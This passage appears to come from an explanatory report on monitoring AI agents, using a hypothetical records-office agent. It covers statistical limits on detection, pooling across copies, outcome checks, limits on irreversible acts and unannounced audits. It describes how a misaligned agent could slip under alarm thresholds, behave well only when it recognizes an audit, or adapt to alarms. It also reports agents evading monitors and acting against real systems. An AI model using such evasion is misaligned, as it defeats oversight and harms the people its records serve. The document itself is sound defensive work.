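The office can work out in advance whether a log contains enough evidence for any monitor to succeed. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An alarm is an event, so if a normal log has a 5% chance of setting it off and the TV between normal and misaligned logs is 10 percentage points, a misaligned log has at most a 15% chance. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a mathematical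 analysis of software for spotting AI-written essays, gives this limit for any detector.

KL divergence is easier to calculate for long logs because it adds up. As *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) shows in one of its proofs, the KL divergence of a whole transcript is the sum of the divergences of its steps, each calculated given what came before. Pinsker's inequality then converts KL into a limit on TV. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) states it as TV ≤ √(KL/2). For n actions with the same KL divergence each, this gives

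catch rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(n × KL / 2)

Over 1,000 actions with a KL of 0.00002 per action, the limit is √0.01, or 10 percentage points. For the records agent, that KL corresponds to about 1.4 more deletions per 1,000 actions than the clerks' 50. No alarm based on counting reads, edits and deletions over 1,000 actions can detect that change reliably. With a 5% false-alarm rate, even the best possible test catches it about 7% of the time, which is less than the limit allows.

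By contrast, a single recorded act of a kind that people never commit exposes the agent. If clerks never export records to an outside server, normal behavior never sets off an alarm on exports, and the chance of catching an agent is the chance that its log contains at least one export.

| Actions observed | Limit for 1.4 extra deletions per 1,000 | Best possible test for them | One export per 1,000 actions |
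|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15% | 7% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 16% | Over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 64% | Practically 100% |

The columns about deletions assume a 5% false-alarm rate, while the export alarm has none.

The table also shows that longer observation reduces the rate of misconduct that can stay hidden. Keeping the limit at 10 percentage points over 100,000 actions instead of 1,000 would require the KL per action to be 100 times smaller. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so the extra deletions would have to fall tenfold, from 1.4 to 0.14 per 1,000 actions. The total could still grow, from 1.4 records over 1,000 actions to about 14 over 100,000. Long observation therefore limits the rate of undetected misconduct better than the total, which matters if every lost complaint is serious.

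The limit also depends on what the log records, since splitting one kind of action into two can raise the KL per action. If the limit is too low, recording one relevant detail can often help more than waiting for more data.

### Gaps and defenses

| What the monitor misses | Defense | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual change that an updated reference absorbs | A retained fixed reference | Alarms about ordinary learning |
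| A change too small for the threshold | Pooling data across copies of the agent | The average can hide one bad copy |
| Conduct outside the measured features | Checks on outcomes | Someone has to know the right outcome |
| Harm done in a single act | Strict limits on irreversible acts | Slower work |
| Misconduct that people also commit | Checks on outcomes, judged by a written standard | Someone has to write the standard and apply it |
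| Different behavior under observation | Unannounced audits | Realistic tests are hard to build |

A fixed reference works best alongside an updated one. The updated chart catches sudden changes without repeatedly flagging what the agent has learned, and the fixed chart shows how far the agent has moved in total. Suppose the agent gets better at recognizing duplicates and its daily deletions rise by one every two days. After 58 days, about half of its daily counts will be above the fixed chart's limit of 129. The office can then review the change and, if it is harmless, approve a new reference. It should also keep the original, because small changes that each look acceptable can add up to a large one that the office would not have approved.

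Human feedback can control the updates. When a user of Wang's prompt-checking drift detector marks an alarm as false, the example of bad practice that triggered it loses 30% of its weight. If the user confirms the alarm, the example gains 10%. The system also tests the adapted examples against the original set. This test matters because it takes about four confirmed alarms to offset one marked false, so a tired user who dismisses real warnings could soon make an example nearly useless. The fixed set of human-rated answers that Li uses to check a grading model avoids this problem.

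**Pooling across copies** provides data faster. If 100 copies of the records agent each make 1.4 extra deletions per 1,000 actions, the office has 100,000 actions to analyze by the time each copy has taken 1,000. The best possible test then catches the change 64% of the time instead of 7%. Pooling requires all the logs to be in one place. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that when each group of agents has its own monitoring system, every system can report normal behavior while a problem affects the whole fleet. Pooling helps much less if only one copy has changed, so the office still needs a chart for each copy.

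Designers should measure how large a change their monitor can distinguish from noise. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) did this for panels of language models whose members might turn adversarial. Its monitor compares the labeling errors each model makes on two batches of questions with known answers. When the model wasn't adversarial in either batch, the difference was 0.033. When it turned adversarial for the last tenth of a batch, the difference was 0.036, barely above noise. For the last fifth, it was 0.074. With more frequent checks, a new problem fills a larger share of the latest batch sooner, but every check needs new questions with known answers.

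### Checking outcomes

Some conduct doesn't show up in the features a monitor records. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of a monitor that had access only to models' actions. Recent models got past it more often than earlier models did. Recording more features helps, but an office can't list every way of doing harm. It may be easier to check whether the finished work is correct.

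Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, compared the two approaches. AI agents wrote programs to play arcade games, manage the capacity of a web service and compile daily reports, among other tasks. They also wrote checks that were supposed to notice when something the program relied on had changed. Cao and colleagues then altered the environments so that some programs failed. They compared the programs' own checks with two outside monitors. One raised an alarm when the records left their normal ranges, and the other only when the success count fell below half its usual level. These are the results for programs by OpenAI's Codex in the three domains where a program can observe its own success and the normal-range monitor was usable:

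| Monitor | Failures missed | Alarms about programs that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| The programs' own checks | 52–64% | 8–23% |
| Normal ranges | 0–18% | 52–69% |
| Success count | 7–9% | 0–11% |

The normal-range monitor caught most failures but also flagged more than half of the programs that had coped with the change. It had the same problem as the fixed reference in Helm and colleagues' simulation, because it detected any kind of change. The success count was much better at separating harmful from harmless change. This is good evidence that a monitor with access to outcomes can do better than the choice between a fixed and an updated reference suggests. It doesn't refute Helm and colleagues' conjecture, because nothing in these environments was trying to avoid detection.

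The approach failed where nobody could observe the outcome. A program that compiles reports has no way to check whether its report is correct, so the success count was unavailable, and the normal-range monitor missed 61% of failures. Many jobs have the same problem. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) notes that in fields such as auditing and law, it often takes professional judgment to decide whether an agent's output is correct. In those cases, the office would have to pay experts to judge samples.

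Better coverage also reduced the misses. In one experiment, Cao and colleagues added checks on 32 relations between recorded variables, such as how one quantity normally changes with another, to an otherwise unchanged program. Most of the misses disappeared, even when they chose the relations at random. Codex wrote much better checks when told that only a broken check would bring it back to make repairs. Its misses fell from 69% to 6% in one of the games and from 95% to 0% for the reports. Three other models still missed at least 84% after the same explanation. An office could reasonably ask its agent to help design checks for accidents, but it shouldn't rely on those checks to detect the agent's misconduct.

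People can also look for problems that nobody thought to measure. *Hodoscope* (2026) compares groups of agent runs, such as runs by different models on the same task, and shows reviewers the actions that are unusually common in one group. In three tests, reviewers guided this way reached a confirmed problem within the first four actions they read, with 6 to 23 times less effort than reading actions at random. The comparison needs a group without the problem, because if every model deletes old complaints, the deletions won't stand out.

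Misconduct that people also commit is even harder to find by comparing the agent with them. If clerks clear 1% of error flags by deleting the records, and the agent does exactly the same, the TV between them is zero. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), on the mathematics of detecting AI-written text, explains that no detector can then do better than random guessing. Yet the agent may do more harm than the clerks, because it can handle 50 times as many records. The office should judge such deletions by a written rule about which records to keep. To apply the rule, someone has to recover and read a random sample of the deleted records, so the office needs to keep deleted records for a while.

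### Limiting what one act can do

An alarm raised after an agent has sent the archive to an outside server comes too late, however strong the evidence, so the office has to prevent acts like this rather than rely on detecting them. It could block outside transfers, move deleted records to a holding area for 60 days, and require a person's approval to erase anything permanently. Most of the agent's work would go on as before, because edits and merges are easy to reverse if the office keeps old versions.

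The time needed for review depends on how narrowly the office defines an irreversible act. Approving all 100 daily deletions at one minute each would take an hour and 40 minutes, and the reviewer would probably stop paying attention. If approval is required only for records with no other copy, and there are five of those a day, review takes five minutes. The holding area also uses storage, and a legal duty to erase personal data may limit how long the office can keep records there.

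Limits can also take away something an agent needs. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute responded after agents acted against real systems during its security tests. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest tests while it tightened that access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. By the start of October 2026, it could resume most of its testing. Such a pause delays testing, but an alarm alone would have left the agents with the same access.

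Some limits can be temporary. Xie suggests that an alarm could trigger recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review or the suspension of one feature. If deletions rose suspiciously, the office could turn off only permanent erasure, so a false alarm would delay some work without stopping the agent.

### Unannounced audits

An agent may behave well only when it recognizes a test. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training may have taught the agent to be careful in situations that look like tests. Announced audits would then give the office too favorable a picture of the agent's ordinary work.

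*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) derives a limit on this difference:

difference in behavior ≤ √(2 × information about the setting)

The left side is the TV between the agent's actions in audits and in ordinary use. The right side is the amount of information, in nats, that all the agent's observations give about which setting it is in. If the agent cannot tell the settings apart, its behavior must be the same in both. Suppose half its runs are audits and it can guess correctly 60% of the time whether a run is an audit. That corresponds to about 0.02 nats, so no kind of behavior can be more than 20 percentage points more common in ordinary use than in audits.

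An agent that deleted old complaints in 30% of its ordinary runs would therefore do so in at least 10% of audits, and a few dozen audits would very probably reveal it. An agent that deleted them in 1% of ordinary runs could behave perfectly in every audit without violating the limit. Audits are a good defense against frequent misconduct but a much weaker one against rare misconduct, unless the audits are almost impossible for the agent to recognize.

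To make an audit hard to recognize, the office could copy real records, add a few old complaints whose correct treatment it knows, and put them in the agent's normal queue at a normal time. Only situations in which an aligned and a misaligned agent would act differently provide evidence, so adding more complaints would give the agent more chances to mishandle one. But a queue full of old complaints would look unusual. Several small audits are therefore better than one large one, though each needs preparation. The office also has to make sure that a test record can't lead to a decision about a real person.

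An agent can also adapt to the monitor by learning from the monitor's responses. If the records agent saves a note every time the office blocks a deletion, it may come to avoid whatever sets off alarms, even if nobody intended to teach it that. The office would then see fewer alarms whether the agent had stopped deleting complaints or had only changed how it deleted them. Keeping the details of alarms out of the agent's memory and training data makes this less likely, but it also prevents the agent from learning from corrections it needs. One compromise is to give the agent feedback on mistakes that people find in its ordinary work but share audit results only with its supervisors.
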